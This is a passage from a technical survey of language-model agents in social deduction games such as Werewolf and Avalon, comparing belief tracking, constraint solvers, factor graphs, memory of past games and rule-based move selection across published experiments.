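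Adding up evidence also assumes that each piece is independent. Three accusations worth +0.2 each would raise the villager's belief from 0.375 to 0.52, almost as much as one accusation from a trusted player. Yet the three accusers could be werewolves working together. The system partly handles duplicate evidence, but coordinated accusations from different players are harder to recognise as duplicates.

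Some beliefs are locked because the observer has private certainty. A werewolf knows its packmates, for example, and no public event changes that.

When the beliefs are active, the code adds a summary of them to the prompt, such as the top suspects or the likely roles, with an instruction to treat it as a subjective signal rather than the truth. The model still chooses the final action. In shadow mode, the code logs the beliefs for later analysis but doesn't show them to the model.

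### The 1,080-game experiment

Gao and colleagues ran 1,080 games with deepseek-chat under eight conditions. In the table, "top suspect correct" is how often the player with the highest werewolf probability was a werewolf, and "action matched" is how often the agent targeted that player.

| Who received beliefs | Games | Good-side wins | Top suspect correct | Action matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
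| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% | – | – |
| Both sides | 200 | 39.0% | 68.6% | 20.7% |
| Good side only | 150 | 25.3% | 49.3% | 37.0% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 89.9% | 9.2% |
| Both, simpler additive updates | 120 | 33.3% | 66.8% | 20.1% |
| Both, told to follow clear beliefs | 80 | 41.2% | 65.3% | 25.0% |
| Both, told more forcefully | 80 | 36.2% | 68.8% | 28.0% |
| Both, heavier computing load | 100 | 30.0% | 70.6% | 28.4% |

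The main comparison is between the first two rows, which used the same 200 random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a game). The good side won only with beliefs on 58 seeds and only without them on 21. On the other 121, the same side won in both conditions. A McNemar test, which compares the 58 with the 21, gives p < 0.001, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

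The size of the gain is less certain. When Gao and colleagues repeated the active-belief condition under a heavier computing load, the good side won only 30% of the games, although neither run had model errors. Across the five conditions in which both sides had beliefs, the good side won 210 of 580 games, or 36%. This figure is rough because the prompts and update rules differed, but it suggests that the earlier 39% may have been slightly high by chance.

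The witch also made fewer serious mistakes with beliefs. Over 200 games, witches without beliefs used their poison 29 times and hit a good player 22 times, while witches with beliefs used it 11 times and hit a good player 4 times. Both killed 7 werewolves, so the improvement came from withholding the poison when the target would have been a good player. The 76% error rate without beliefs was no better than choosing a target at random, since 5 of the 8 other players are good at the start.

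Better use of poison can explain at most about half of the 37 additional wins, even if avoiding each of the 18 mistakes turned a loss into a win.

Since agents often acted against the belief state, Gao and colleagues tried telling them more forcefully to follow it. This raised the rate of matching actions only from 25% to 28%, and the good side's win rate fell from 41% to 36%, a difference well within the margin of error for 80 games. They suggest that the beliefs were often too evenly spread across players to be worth following. If the top suspect is barely ahead of the next two players, an instruction to follow the ranking makes the agent act more confidently than its beliefs justify.

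### Doubts about the cause

Gao and colleagues decline to attribute the higher win rate to the content of the beliefs. When only the good side had beliefs, it won 25.3% of games, which is not clearly different from the 20.5% without beliefs. When only the werewolves had beliefs, the good side won 31.3%. If beliefs worked by telling good players who the werewolves are, giving them to the good side alone should have produced most of the benefit.

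The 6-point difference between those two one-sided conditions could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 10 points. The good side won 25.3% of games when only it received beliefs and 39.0% when the werewolves received them too, a difference larger than its margin of error. The belief section seems to have made the werewolves play worse.

The summary may have drawn attention to the wrong players. A werewolf's beliefs about its packmates are locked, so packmates would usually top its list of suspects. In the werewolves-only condition, the top suspect was a werewolf about 90% of the time, and the agents targeted that player in 9% of decisions. Some of these decisions may have been deliberate sacrifices, but a prompt that keeps presenting packmates as suspects might also lead a model to act against them by mistake. Gao and colleagues leave the mechanism open but suggest that werewolves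 would benefit more from estimates of who the seer, witch and hunter are.

Another reason for doubt is that agents with beliefs targeted the top suspect only 21% of the time. Gao and colleagues point out that this is a lower bound on how much the agents used the beliefs, since they could also use them to rule players out or to speak more cautiously. The figure is also an average over both sides, and werewolves have good reason not to attack their packmates. When only the good side had beliefs, its actions matched the top suspect 37% of the time, compared with about 12% for an agent picking one of eight players at random. Good players therefore seem to have followed the beliefs fairly often, or to have reached the same suspicions independently.

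The good side's beliefs weren't very accurate. In the good-side-only condition, the top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with 37.5% to 43% for a random first vote. The average probability assigned to being a werewolf was only 4 percentage points higher for real werewolves than for good players. The main condition's figure of 68.6% is much higher because it includes the beliefs of werewolves, who know who the werewolves are.

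The baseline is also a problem because the agents without beliefs kept a prompt designed around beliefs, with only the beliefs themselves removed. This may have handicapped them, for example if the remaining instructions referred to the missing information. Gao and colleagues therefore want to test a prompt written from the start without a belief section.

If agents with the native prompt won about 39% of their games as the good side, that would mean a badly fitting prompt had weakened the original baseline and the beliefs only made up for it. If they won about 20%, the gain would have to come from the added belief section, though not necessarily from the probabilities in it. To test whether the probabilities matter, Gao and colleagues propose shuffling the beliefs, which keeps the layout but destroys the information. They had not run either control, so for now the result applies only to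 the active-belief condition as a whole.

### Counting the possible role assignments

Under the rules of these games, some evidence makes certain role assignments impossible, so it needs no hand-set weights. In a six-player game of Avalon, for example, a loyal servant knows that two of the other five players, A to E, are evil, which leaves 10 possible evil pairs.

A and B go on the first quest and it fails. At least one of them is evil, which rules out 3 of the 10 possible evil pairs and leaves 7. A belongs to 4 of these, so the probability that A is evil is 4/7, or 57%. C belongs to 2, so the probability that C is evil is 2/7, or 29%. The servant then goes on the second quest with C and D, and it fails too. One evil player must therefore be A or B, and the other must be C or D. Four pairs remain and none includes E, so E must be good.

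Smaller reasoning models can miss this. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, described a five-player version of the puzzle to DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the puzzle, two separate pairs had each failed a quest, but the models didn't conclude that the fifth player had to be good. The sample answer in the paper gives every player a 50% chance of being evil.

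Xu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CSP4SDG*, built a solver that applies this kind of elimination and also takes account of what players say. A language model, gpt-4.1-mini, first converts the game log into constraints. Hard constraints, such as a failed quest or a revealed role, rule out assignments completely. Statements are soft constraints, which make some of the remaining assignments more probable than others. The solver gives each remaining assignment $a$ a score:

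$$S(a) = \left(\prod_{c \in A,\ a \models c} w_A\right)\left(1 + \sum_{h \in H,\ a \models h} w_H(h)\right)$$

$A$ is the set of direct claims, such as "I am Percival", and $H$ is the set of weaker hints, such as a vague suspicion or a vote for a team. The notation $a \models c$ means that claim $c$ is true under assignment $a$. Each direct claim that holds multiplies the score by a large number $w_A$, while each hint adds a small amount. The solver can set that amount automatically, based on how much the hint reduces uncertainty about roles. Dividing an assignment's score by the total of all scores gives its probability.

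This method gives a direct claim the same large weight whether it is true or a lie by Morgana. Hard evidence can contradict the lie, but the speaker's past behaviour does not affect the weight, whereas Gao and colleagues reduce it when the speaker is not credible.

Xu, Meng and colleagues tested the solver on records of games between people, including 21 six-player Avalon games with full dialogue. The table shows how accurately the solver identified each player's exact role, using all statements and hints, in those of the 21 games in which good players made no false role claims.

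| Point of view | Random | Model alone | Solver alone | Model given the solver's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | 40% | 20% | 65% | 42% |
| Percival | 40% | 16% | 76% | 48% |
| Loyal servant | 33% | 13% | 60% | 12% |

The model alone did much worse than random guessing. Weak deduction should give results near chance, so the model probably had some other difficulty, perhaps with producing a consistent table of probabilities. The gap between the model and the solver therefore exaggerates the difference in their ability to reason about the game.

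The last column is more surprising because the model could have copied the solver's probabilities and most likely assignment from its prompt. Its accuracy from the loyal servant's point of view was still only 12%, compared with the solver's 60%. Including good beliefs in the prompt evidently doesn't ensure that the model will use them, even when its only task is to report beliefs.

The model was better at using the solver in Mafia, which is similar to Werewolf. In 44 human games, a solver that used only hard evidence was 72% accurate from the point of view of an ordinary good player. The model was 56% accurate alone and 70% accurate with the solver's results. Since most players in Mafia have the same role, random guessing already gives 69%.

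Players' opinions sometimes made the solver less accurate. In Mafia, its most likely assignment had 91% of the roles right when it used hard evidence alone, but only 76% when it also used suspicions and votes. In Avalon, its accuracy for a loyal servant rose from 53% to 65% when it used claims and hints. Both collections of games were small, so the difference may not hold for Mafia and Avalon in general, but it suggests that designers should test whether conversation improves a belief state before giving it much weight.

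### Graphs of trust

A belief state can also record how much players trust one another. In *GRATR* (2024), an agent for eight-player Werewolf keeps a graph with players as nodes and the evidence between them as links. To judge one player, the program starts from the players with the highest trust scores, follows their links to other players, and combines the evidence it finds into chains that update the scores. The language model can then reason from these chains rather than from the whole conversation.

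This gives trusted players' opinions more influence, much as the credibility factor does in Gao and colleagues' system. It has a similar weakness, because a werewolf who gains the agent's trust early can affect how it judges everyone else.

### A factor graph for Avalon

Rahimirad and colleagues built an agent called GRAIL that combines elimination with statistics from past games. They used a simplified version of Avalon with four good players, two evil players and no special roles. Without Merlin, the good side has no secret to protect, so it only has to work out who is evil and persuade the others.

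GRAIL stores its beliefs in a factor graph, a network that connects variables to functions describing how they depend on one another. The unknown variables are whether each player is good or evil, and the graph also includes the team, votes and result of each quest. One function gives zero weight to any assignment of roles without exactly two evil players. Others estimate how likely each player is to be evil, given the quests so far.

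A small neural network provides those estimates, so a designer doesn't have to choose the weights. It was trained only on the teams, votes and results of more than 100,000 online games between people, although 2,500 to 5,000 games turned out to be enough. Belief propagation, a standard algorithm, then passes messages through the graph for up to 20 rounds, stopping earlier if the beliefs settle. GRAIL's version searches for the single most probable assignment of roles and derives each player's score from that search.

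Conversation has a limited role. After reading the chat, the language model says whether each player's probability of being evil should increase, decrease or stay the same. Code turns the answer into a starting probability of $0.5 + \beta$ for an increase, $0.5 - \beta$ for a decrease or 0.5 for no change, and $\beta$ is larger later in the game. Rahimirad and colleagues ask only for a direction because language models often handle numbers badly.

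Code also makes GRAIL's decisions. When GRAIL leads, it proposes the players it rates most likely to be good. It approves a team only if it rates every member as more likely good than evil, except on the first quest, when it always approves. The language model writes messages to support these choices but does not vote. In the Werewolf system, the model did vote and could ignore its beliefs when doing so.

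Rahimirad and colleagues had teams of four good agents play teams of two evil agents, with 20 games per pairing. GRAIL and ReCon both ran on GPT-4.1. The other two agents were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The table shows how often the good side won.

| Good side | Against ReCon | Against DeepSeek-R1 | Against o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 45% | 70% | 90% |
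| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| ReCon | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 5% | 25% | 50% |

GRAIL and the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 performed about equally well. With 20 games per cell, the difference against ReCon could easily be due to chance. But GRAIL produced only about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) per game, compared with 45,000 for the reasoning agents.

The table also reports a new, independent test of ReCon in Avalon, using a stronger model than was available in 2023. ReCon did far worse than GRAIL on the good side. The lack of a Merlin may have hurt it, because its second-order step had no secret to protect. On the evil side, it was the hardest opponent for every good team.

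### What the graph and the language model contributed

Rahimirad and colleagues tested the parts of GRAIL separately and together on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, running 40 games per version. The version that based its beliefs only on the language model's reading of the chat won far less often with the smaller models. The version that used only the graph won 75% of its games even with the 8-billion-parameter model. The complete agent did better than either. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it also won more often than a reasoning agent that used the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

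The smaller models were poor at detecting evil players from conversation. Rahimirad and colleagues scored the models' judgements with F1, which combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of evil players found. The 405-billion-parameter model scored 0.73, the 70-billion model 0.60 and the 8-billion model 0.47. An agent that accused all five other players would score 0.57, which is higher than the 8-billion model's score.

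Reading the chat made little difference to accuracy even with the largest model. When Rahimirad and colleagues increased $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.25, belief accuracy stayed between 88% and 90% with that model and fell from 89% to 76% with the 8-billion-parameter model. In games between agents, most of GRAIL's information about roles must therefore have come from quests and votes. Its win rate with a small model mainly measures the graph and the voting rule, and is weak evidence that the language model can detect lies.

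Explicit beliefs may also have made the agents' messages more accurate. GPT-4.1 checked the messages for false statements about the game, such as placing a player on a failed quest they hadn't joined, and it agreed with human labels on 95 of 100 test messages. It found errors in 9% of GRAIL's messages with the 405-billion-parameter Llama and 25% with the 8-billion-parameter one. The reasoning agent's rates were 20% with the full DeepSeek-R1 and 33% with the 8-billion-parameter version. The agents' prompts differed in other ways too, so the belief state may not explain the whole difference.

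GRAIL was less successful at convincing its teammates. Four ReCon agents playing the good side won 20% of their games on average against ReCon and o4-mini. Replacing one of them with GRAIL raised this only to 23%, while replacing two raised it to 43%, three to 65% and all four to 68%. A proposed team needs four votes in a six-player game, so one well-informed player has to persuade others. Several GRAIL agents can vote the same way because they run the same calculation. Rahimirad and colleagues acknowledge that GRAIL often fails to explain its reasoning persuasively and that its copies tend to repeat one another.

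### Games against people

Rahimirad and colleagues also tested GRAIL with 44 human participants, nearly all in groups of three. Two people played the evil side, and one played the good side with three agents. The participants didn't know beforehand that some players were agents, although a few noticed during the games. The good side won 67% of 15 games with GRAIL and 27% of 15 games with o4-mini.

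The difference is large, but the sample is small and the test gives p = 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. GRAIL was also compared with a fairly weak rival. Rahimirad and colleagues had wanted to use DeepSeek-R1, which did much better than o4-mini in the agent games, but its service was too slow and unreliable for live play. No games had an all-human good side, so the 67% doesn't show whether GRAIL wins more often than people would.

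In individual votes, GRAIL was better than the human good players at approving all-good teams and rejecting the others (p = 0.007). Participants also rated its comments as more helpful than those of human players (p = 0.035), which is somewhat surprising because the agent struggles to persuade. The participants were novices, and GRAIL, whose graph was trained on 100,000 games, may have done better against them than it would against experienced players.

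GRAIL's beliefs still separated good from evil players by the end of games with people, but with much less confidence than in games between agents. Its reading of the chat also changed those beliefs more, which suggests that conversation provides more useful evidence when people are playing.

GRAIL has played only on the good side. Evil players and Merlin already know who is evil, so a graph for working that out would be of little use to them. They need to know whom the other players suspect. Rahimirad and colleagues plan to add such second-order beliefs, which the system by Gao and colleagues also mostly lacks.

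## Retrieving earlier messages and past games

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so evidence from an earlier day or game has to be in the prompt. In 2023, Xu, Wang and colleagues built a scaffold for seven-player Werewolf that adds information from both. Their model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, could not process the full discussion of a game at once, so one part of the scaffold selects messages from the current game. Another part, the experience pool, turns finished games into advice.

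### Fitting a game into a short prompt

The prompt always includes the latest 15 messages, or about two rounds of speeches among seven players. Code scores the older messages and adds a limited number of the highest-scoring ones. A message gets 5 points if it tells the agent its own role, 4 if it reports that a player is out of the game, 3 if it reveals or guesses someone's role, 2 if it mentions that the witch has used a potion, and 1 otherwise. These rules are quick to apply but don't check whether a statement is true, so a werewolf's claim to be the seer gets the same 3 points as the real seer's.

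The rest of the history reaches the prompt through a reflection, a private summary of the situation. The model first chooses five questions from a list of nine, of which six are the same for every role and three are specific to its role, such as whether the witch should use a potion now. It then adds two questions of its own. For each of the seven questions, Sentence-BERT, a small network that converts texts into vectors so that similar texts can be found, picks out the closest messages from the whole game. The language model answers each question from those messages in at most two sentences, then writes the reflection from the answers and the selected messages.

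The prepared list of questions was useful because the model's own questions were generic. Without the list, agents in different roles all asked similar questions, such as whether anyone had been acting suspiciously.

With experience switched on, one statement takes about 12 calls to the model: one to choose questions, one to add more, seven to answer them, and one each for the reflection, the advice from past games and the final reply. Each call can introduce an error. Xu, Wang and colleagues print a complete example in which a witch says in one answer that it should use its poison and in two others that it will wait. In its final reasoning, the witch says that there isn't enough evidence to accuse anyone, then decides to kill Player 1. The moderator had asked whom it wanted to protect. Unless that question is a misprint, the witch made an error that the same paper lists as a hallucination.

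Lan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation*, used a simpler method for six-player Avalon with gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, a version with a longer input limit. After each round, the model summarises its existing memory, and the program adds the new messages to the summary. An early statement therefore passes through several summaries, and any detail that one of them omits is lost. The question method searches the original messages each time, so it can still find a first-day claim on the fourth day if a question matches it.

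Xu, Wang and colleagues removed the components one at a time to check that each was needed. Without the messages selected by rule, for example, agents treated dead players as alive or forgot roles that had been revealed. A human annotator then judged 50 outputs from each version as reasonable or unreasonable, counting invented facts, forgotten roles and counter-intuitive actions as unreasonable. The complete agent had the highest share of reasonable outputs. With only 50 outputs per version, differences smaller than about 15 to 20 percentage points could be due to chance. The rating is also a weak measure of playing strength, since a player can make sensible statements and still lose, and the paper gives no win rates for the reduced versions.

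### How the experience pool scores a game

After each game, the program stores the reflections and responses of all seven players, including the werewolves. Each pair gets a score based on the result and on $T$, the number of days the game lasted:

$$s = \begin{cases} 1000 - T & \text{if the player's side won} \\ T & \text{if it lost} \end{cases}$$

The idea is to reward winning above all, then winning quickly or losing slowly.

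If the village wins in three days, every response from a good player scores 1,000 − 3 = 997, and every response from a werewolf scores 3. A villager's blunder in persuading the others to vote out the witch on the first day therefore scores 997, the same as the seer's correct accusation on the third day. A werewolf's lie that nearly won the game scores 3. Researchers who train a model's weights on game results face the same difficulty, but they can average over far more games.

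*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes this problem in games with no hidden information, where a similar memory counts every move in a won game as good and every move in a lost game as bad. In those games, how good a move is depends only on the current position, so enough examples of the same position could correct the error. In Werewolf, the same reflection can describe two games with different werewolves, so a vote that was right in one would be wrong in the other.

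In a new game, the program uses the agent's current reflection to search the stored cases. It retrieves up to 50 cases whose reflections have a cosine similarity above 0.85 to the current one, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The reflection template opens with the player's role ("As the witch, I observed that..."), so the matches probably come mostly from players in the same role.

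In early trials, using all the retrieved cases could make the agents play worse. Xu, Wang and colleagues attributed this to the false assumption that winners always play well. They noticed that the lowest-scoring case was usually bad and that cases near the median were more likely to be good, so they kept only the lowest-scoring case and those near the median. The model compares the bad case with the others and writes one sentence of advice.

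The median score is a strange way to pick good examples for a side that usually loses. If the retrieved scores are 2, 3, 4, 5, 995, 996 and 997, the median is 5, which comes from a game lost in five days. The examples treated as good would then include slow defeats, and the model would partly learn to delay losing.

The advice is also very general. The prompt tells the model that the cases differ mainly in whether the player acted or passed, and asks for an unconditional recommendation. One resulting recommendation was to "vote to kill someone based on your observation and analysis". This doesn't help a villager decide whom to suspect, but it might help a model that passes too often, because a village that never votes anyone out cannot win by voting.

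### Results with gpt-3.5-turbo

Xu, Wang and colleagues built pools from 10, 20, 30 and 40 games. They played 50 test games with each pool and gave the advice only to the good side.

| Games in the pool | Good side's win rate | Length of games |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or 20 | Higher than without a pool | Longer |
| 30 | Little change | Clearly longer |
| 40 | Slightly higher | Shorter |

The agents did not improve steadily with more experience. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the pattern could be random variation around a small benefit or no benefit. Game length doesn't show whether experience helped, because a stronger village may lengthen the games it loses and shorten the ones it wins. Xu, Wang and colleagues suspect that their simple scores and prompts gave the agents too weak a signal.

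The werewolves' use of camouflage (statements that hide a role or mislead others) changed with the size of the villagers' pool, so they were not the constant baseline they were meant to be. The villagers' use of camouflage changed too, possibly because their pool included werewolves' statements. If the werewolves became more deceptive in response, the villagers could have improved with 30 games even though their win rate was flat. Some of the gains with smaller pools would be due to weaker opposition if the werewolves instead became easier to see through.

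The agents may also have come to trust one another more. Players formed more mutual trust in a game with the 20-game pool than in a game without it, and Xu, Wang and colleagues suggest that this contributed to the higher win rate. But the comparison covers only one game of each kind.

They also tested whether the agents' strategic behaviour was copied from Werewolf games in the training data. They replaced the role names with unrelated ones, such as "pretty girl" for werewolf, or with names that meant the opposite, and report that similar behaviour still appeared. This makes it unlikely that the behaviour depends on the word "werewolf". However, the rules still described a secret team that kills at night, so a model could have recognised the game from them, and the paper doesn't give counts of each behaviour under the new names.

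### Retrieval at the vote

*WEREWOLF-PLUS* (Xia, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the experience pool to a platform for games of 8 to 12 players and uses it only for voting. Before each vote, the agent summarises the debate and searches for similar summaries from past games. The score formula is unchanged, but the similarity threshold is 0.5, and the agent receives the highest-scoring matches.

This selection rule favours the fastest victories. A vote from a game won in two days scores 998 and ranks above one from a game won in four, even if the first player voted for a teammate and won because of the others. Xu, Wang and colleagues had avoided the top scores. The lower threshold also admits less similar situations, although the two thresholds aren't strictly comparable because the systems compare different texts.

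In the main test, ByteDance's Doubao model played the good side in 12-player games, with 10 games per condition. Vote success is the share of important votes that succeeded against the werewolves.

| Werewolves | Pool | Role identification | Vote success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 0.66 | 0.65 |

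The pool coincided with a small gain against the stronger opponent and a much larger loss against the weaker one. Xia and colleagues suggest that the loss occurred because special roles such as the seer and witch contributed too little. That explanation is hard to accept because the combined score for those roles rose from 0.39 to 0.55 in the same games. With only 10 games, neither change is reliable.

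Xia and colleagues also gave the pool to every player in eight-player games with an elected sheriff. Vote success rose in five of six pairings but fell from 0.13 to 0 for GPT-4o-mini playing against DeepSeek-V3. They report that most models' influence as sheriff improved, but four of the 12 influence scores rose, six fell and two stayed at zero.

### Written lessons instead of old cases

An agent can also turn each finished game into general advice and store it, so it doesn't need to find a similar situation later. In the Avalon system by Lan and colleagues, the model writes three suggestions for its role after a game, referring to roles rather than particular players. It then merges them into its existing strategy and also summarises the strategies of the other roles.

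This agent played 10 consecutive games on each side against an Avalon adaptation of the Werewolf agent by Xu, Wang and colleagues. It won 90% of its games as good and 100% as evil, compared with 50% and 60% without strategy learning. Across both sides, it won 19 of 20 games with strategy learning and 11 of 20 without. If the games were independent, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 100 tries. They weren't quite independent, because each game began with the strategy text from the one before, so one good rewrite could help in all later games.

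*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) gives written lessons only to the Jester, a role added to its ten-player game. The Jester belongs to neither side and wins by being voted out. After each game, the model records what worked for the Jester, and the next Jester reads the accumulated list. One lesson from GPT-4.1 was to accuse several players in quick succession to seem erratic.

Over 10 games per condition, the lessons raised the Jester's win rate from 30% to 70% with DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 40% to 60% with Llama-3.3-70B, but lowered it from 70% to 60% with GPT-4.1. In those games, the same player name was always the Jester. When Mittal shuffled the names and played about 30 games per condition with GPT-4.1, the lessons raised the win rate from 62.5% to 93.3%. Mittal argues that shuffling removed a shortcut based on names, which made the lessons more valuable. But the earlier decline was a difference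 of one game in ten, so it may have been due to chance.

In the larger GPT-4.1 test, one role's memory also affected players who didn't have it. When the Jester had the lessons, the villagers' win rate fell from 28% to 3%, while the werewolves' fell only from 9% to 3%. With Llama-3.3-70B, the other players became less suspicious of the doctor, whose prompt had not changed. Agents without memory are therefore a poor fixed standard in this game too.

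### Remembering particular players

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) tests whether agents learn one another's habits over repeated games, as people who play together regularly do. The agents, all running GPT-5.1, played Avalon. After each game, the program revealed everyone's role, and each agent wrote a short assessment of its own play and a note on every other player. Its next prompt contained its last three self-assessments and its accumulated notes on the others.

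Five agents with fixed names played 50 games in this way, and their discussions contained 105 explicit references to past games. By game 20, Alice and Diana had received the most positive descriptions, such as "trustworthy", and Bob and Eve the fewest. In the remaining games, Alice and Diana filled 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 filled by Bob and Eve. When Ellawela left out places that leaders gave themselves, the difference was 38%.

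This reputation seems to have affected play, but it was a doubtful guide to loyalty. All five agents were copies of one model, so Alice was not inherently more honest than Eve. Their reputations probably grew out of the roles they happened to receive and the notes that others wrote early on. The program also dealt new roles at random each game, so a player who was good in one game was no more likely to be good in the next. In game 35, Bob warned that relying on past games "can be a trap if either of you rolled evil this time".

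Memory would be more useful if agents could learn from it how a player's behaviour changes with their role. The notes appear to record such differences. Agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. But they wrote these notes after learning his role, so the descriptions may be hindsight. Asking for the descriptions before roles are revealed would test whether agents could see the difference during play.

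Ellawela also compared 60 games with memory and 60 without, using groups of 5 to 10 players. The evil side won 40 games with memory and 48 without. Memory may have helped the good side, but the difference of 13 percentage points is within the margin of error of about 16 points. Half of the difference comes from the nine-player games, where evil won 5 of 10 with memory and 9 of 10 without.

Profiles of other players might be more informative when the players differ. *EvolveMAS* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used five different models, from Gemini-2.5-Pro to the much smaller Qwen3-14B, to play One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a version of Werewolf with a single night and a single vote. Each player's separate memory agent, running on GPT-4o-mini, records events and general patterns and briefly summarizes what currently matters. After a game, the player uses this record and the result to update its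 strategies and its profiles of the other players.

| Who had the memory system | Village wins in 100 games |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 54% |
| Village only | 62% |
| Werewolf side only | 30% |
| Both sides | 48% |

Wu and colleagues accept that the village's 8-point gain could be chance, but the werewolves' 24-point gain is well beyond the margin of about 13 points. Earlier tests may therefore have given memory to the side that benefits less. Xu, Wang and colleagues withheld their pool from the werewolves, and Xia and colleagues tested only the good side in their 12-player games. Xia and colleagues' reason was that werewolves already know who is on which side, but werewolves can still learn which lies work.

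How the agents stored their memory seems to have mattered. When players managed their own notes inside their main prompt, the werewolf side won 42% of games, slightly less than the 46% it won without memory. But the memory agent is also an extra model doing extra work, and Wu and colleagues didn't test the parts of their system separately in Werewolf. The examples of useful stored knowledge from these games were facts about the rules, such as the order of night actions, which can expose an impossible claim. Those facts would help against any opponent, so the result isn't clear evidence that profiles of particular players work.

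### When the whole game fits in the prompt

Recent models accept much longer inputs, so agents mostly don't need to select messages within a single game. Mittal passed the entire conversation to every player. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also included the model's own earlier reasoning in the log. With a complete log, an agent won't miss a first-day claim because a search failed to find it, though it may still overlook the claim among everything else in the log.

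A reflection may still be useful because it makes the model assess the situation before acting. In the 2023 experiments, removing the reflection from the witch's prompt led the agent to poison a player mainly for having voted against it, though the agent admitted that the player might be an innocent villager. That is only one example, and newer reasoning models may assess the situation without a separate step.

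Cost is another reason to shorten a history. Wu and colleagues measured this in a series of bargaining conversations rather than in Werewolf. The cost per conversation rose from $0.0071 for the first to $0.0341 for the eighth with the raw history in the prompt, but only from $0.0084 to $0.0105 with the memory agent. Cost became a problem long before the input limit did, since the raw history filled just 6.5% of the available input by the eighth conversation.

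Shortening can also make it harder to combine facts. In a separate test with questions about long conversations, answers based on the memory agent's records were correct more often than answers based on the players' own notes when a question depended on one fact (30.9% against 17.0%), but less often when it combined facts from different sessions (26.0% against 42.7%). Catching a liar often requires combining facts this way, for instance when a player's claim on the third day contradicts their vote on the first.

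A designer still has to add memory of earlier games, however long the model's input limit is. The value of that memory may depend on the model. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) reports that in *Visual Allusions*, a game of giving and guessing clues rather than a hidden-role game, remembering the last three rounds improved the scores of Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did little for GPT-5's storytelling.

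A model with room for 50 complete transcripts would still have to work out which moves caused the wins. The game engine's record of every player's role could help with this, though the 2023 score did not use it. A designer could score each stored vote or use of poison by whether it targeted a werewolf. Speeches are harder to score, because the true roles show whether a claim was false but not whether it changed anyone's vote.

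## Choosing what to say or do with rules, trained selectors and search

Even an agent with a good memory and accurate beliefs has to choose between several legal moves, and language models are often biased toward particular moves. Xu, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured rock over 100 games of rock-paper-scissors, even though it correctly stated that a player should pick each move at random.

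An opponent who notices such an action bias can exploit it. If a player chooses rock 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 60% of games and loses 20%.

Werewolf has similar situations. Suppose only a werewolf, the seer and the doctor are left, and all three know who is who. The werewolf wins if it kills either of the others that night. If the doctor protects the right player, the two good players can vote the werewolf out the next day. A werewolf who picks its victim at random wins half the time, whatever the doctor does. Xu, Yu and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo this choice 10 times, and it attacked the doctor 9 times. A doctor who knew this could protect itself and win about nine games in ten. Ten trials are few, but choosing at random would give a split this uneven only about 2% of the time.

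More recent work suggests that the problem remains. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested models at matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. The models had trouble choosing the right probabilities and following them. An external source of random numbers largely fixed the trouble with following them, but some models stopped using it as their own prize grew. An opponent could start exploiting a model after seeing relatively few of its choices.

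Xu, Yu and colleagues attribute the bias to the model's training data. The tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant may also contribute. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested models with and without this tuning at rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read their probabilities and play the best reply. The tuned models did worse, and the paper tries to explain this by how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one move.

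A random-number generator would help the werewolf choose its last victim, but most choices in these games also need judgement, such as whether a seer should report a werewolf.

### Rules that override the model

The simplest remedy is to hard-code the right move. *An Implementation of Werewolf Agent That does not Truly Trust LLMs* (Sato, Ozaki and Yokoyama, 2024) does this for five-player Werewolf, which has two villagers, a seer, a werewolf and a "possessed" human who has no special abilities and wins if the werewolf wins.

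GPT-4 writes a reply to the conversation. The program also uses a language model to extract, in a fixed format, who plans to vote for whom and what results the seer has announced. Ordinary code then checks for 14 situations and, if it finds one, can send a prewritten sentence instead of GPT-4's reply.

One rule applies when the seer has exposed the werewolf. If nobody else claims to be the seer, the werewolf's side has almost no chance of winning. GPT-4 only denied being a werewolf and said the seer was wrong. The rule instead supplies a prewritten sentence in which the werewolf claims to be the real seer and to have found that the accuser is a werewolf. The werewolf always tells the same lie, but this does little harm because a falsely accused seer would say much the same thing.

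Another rule makes the agent stop talking once the other players have indicated their votes, and ask anyone who hasn't. GPT-4 on its own tended to repeat whom it was voting for, which invited more conversation.

Ten volunteers, mostly from the researchers' laboratories, rated replies from both agents on a scale of 1 to 5 without knowing which agent had written them. The agent with rules scored 4.00 for deceptiveness, compared with 1.95 for plain GPT-4, and 3.90 for closing a conversation, compared with 2.90. The deceptiveness score comes from only two test situations and measures raters' opinions of the lie rather than its effect on votes. The rules also depend on GPT-4 reading the conversation correctly. If it misses a claim or a vote, the code may send a sentence that doesn't fit.

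### Deciding when to speak

Most research versions of Werewolf give each player a turn to speak. In a new track of the AIWolfDial contest, agents may speak at any time, up to four times in a ten-minute day. An agent can then look suspicious by staying silent or expose its role by speaking too freely.

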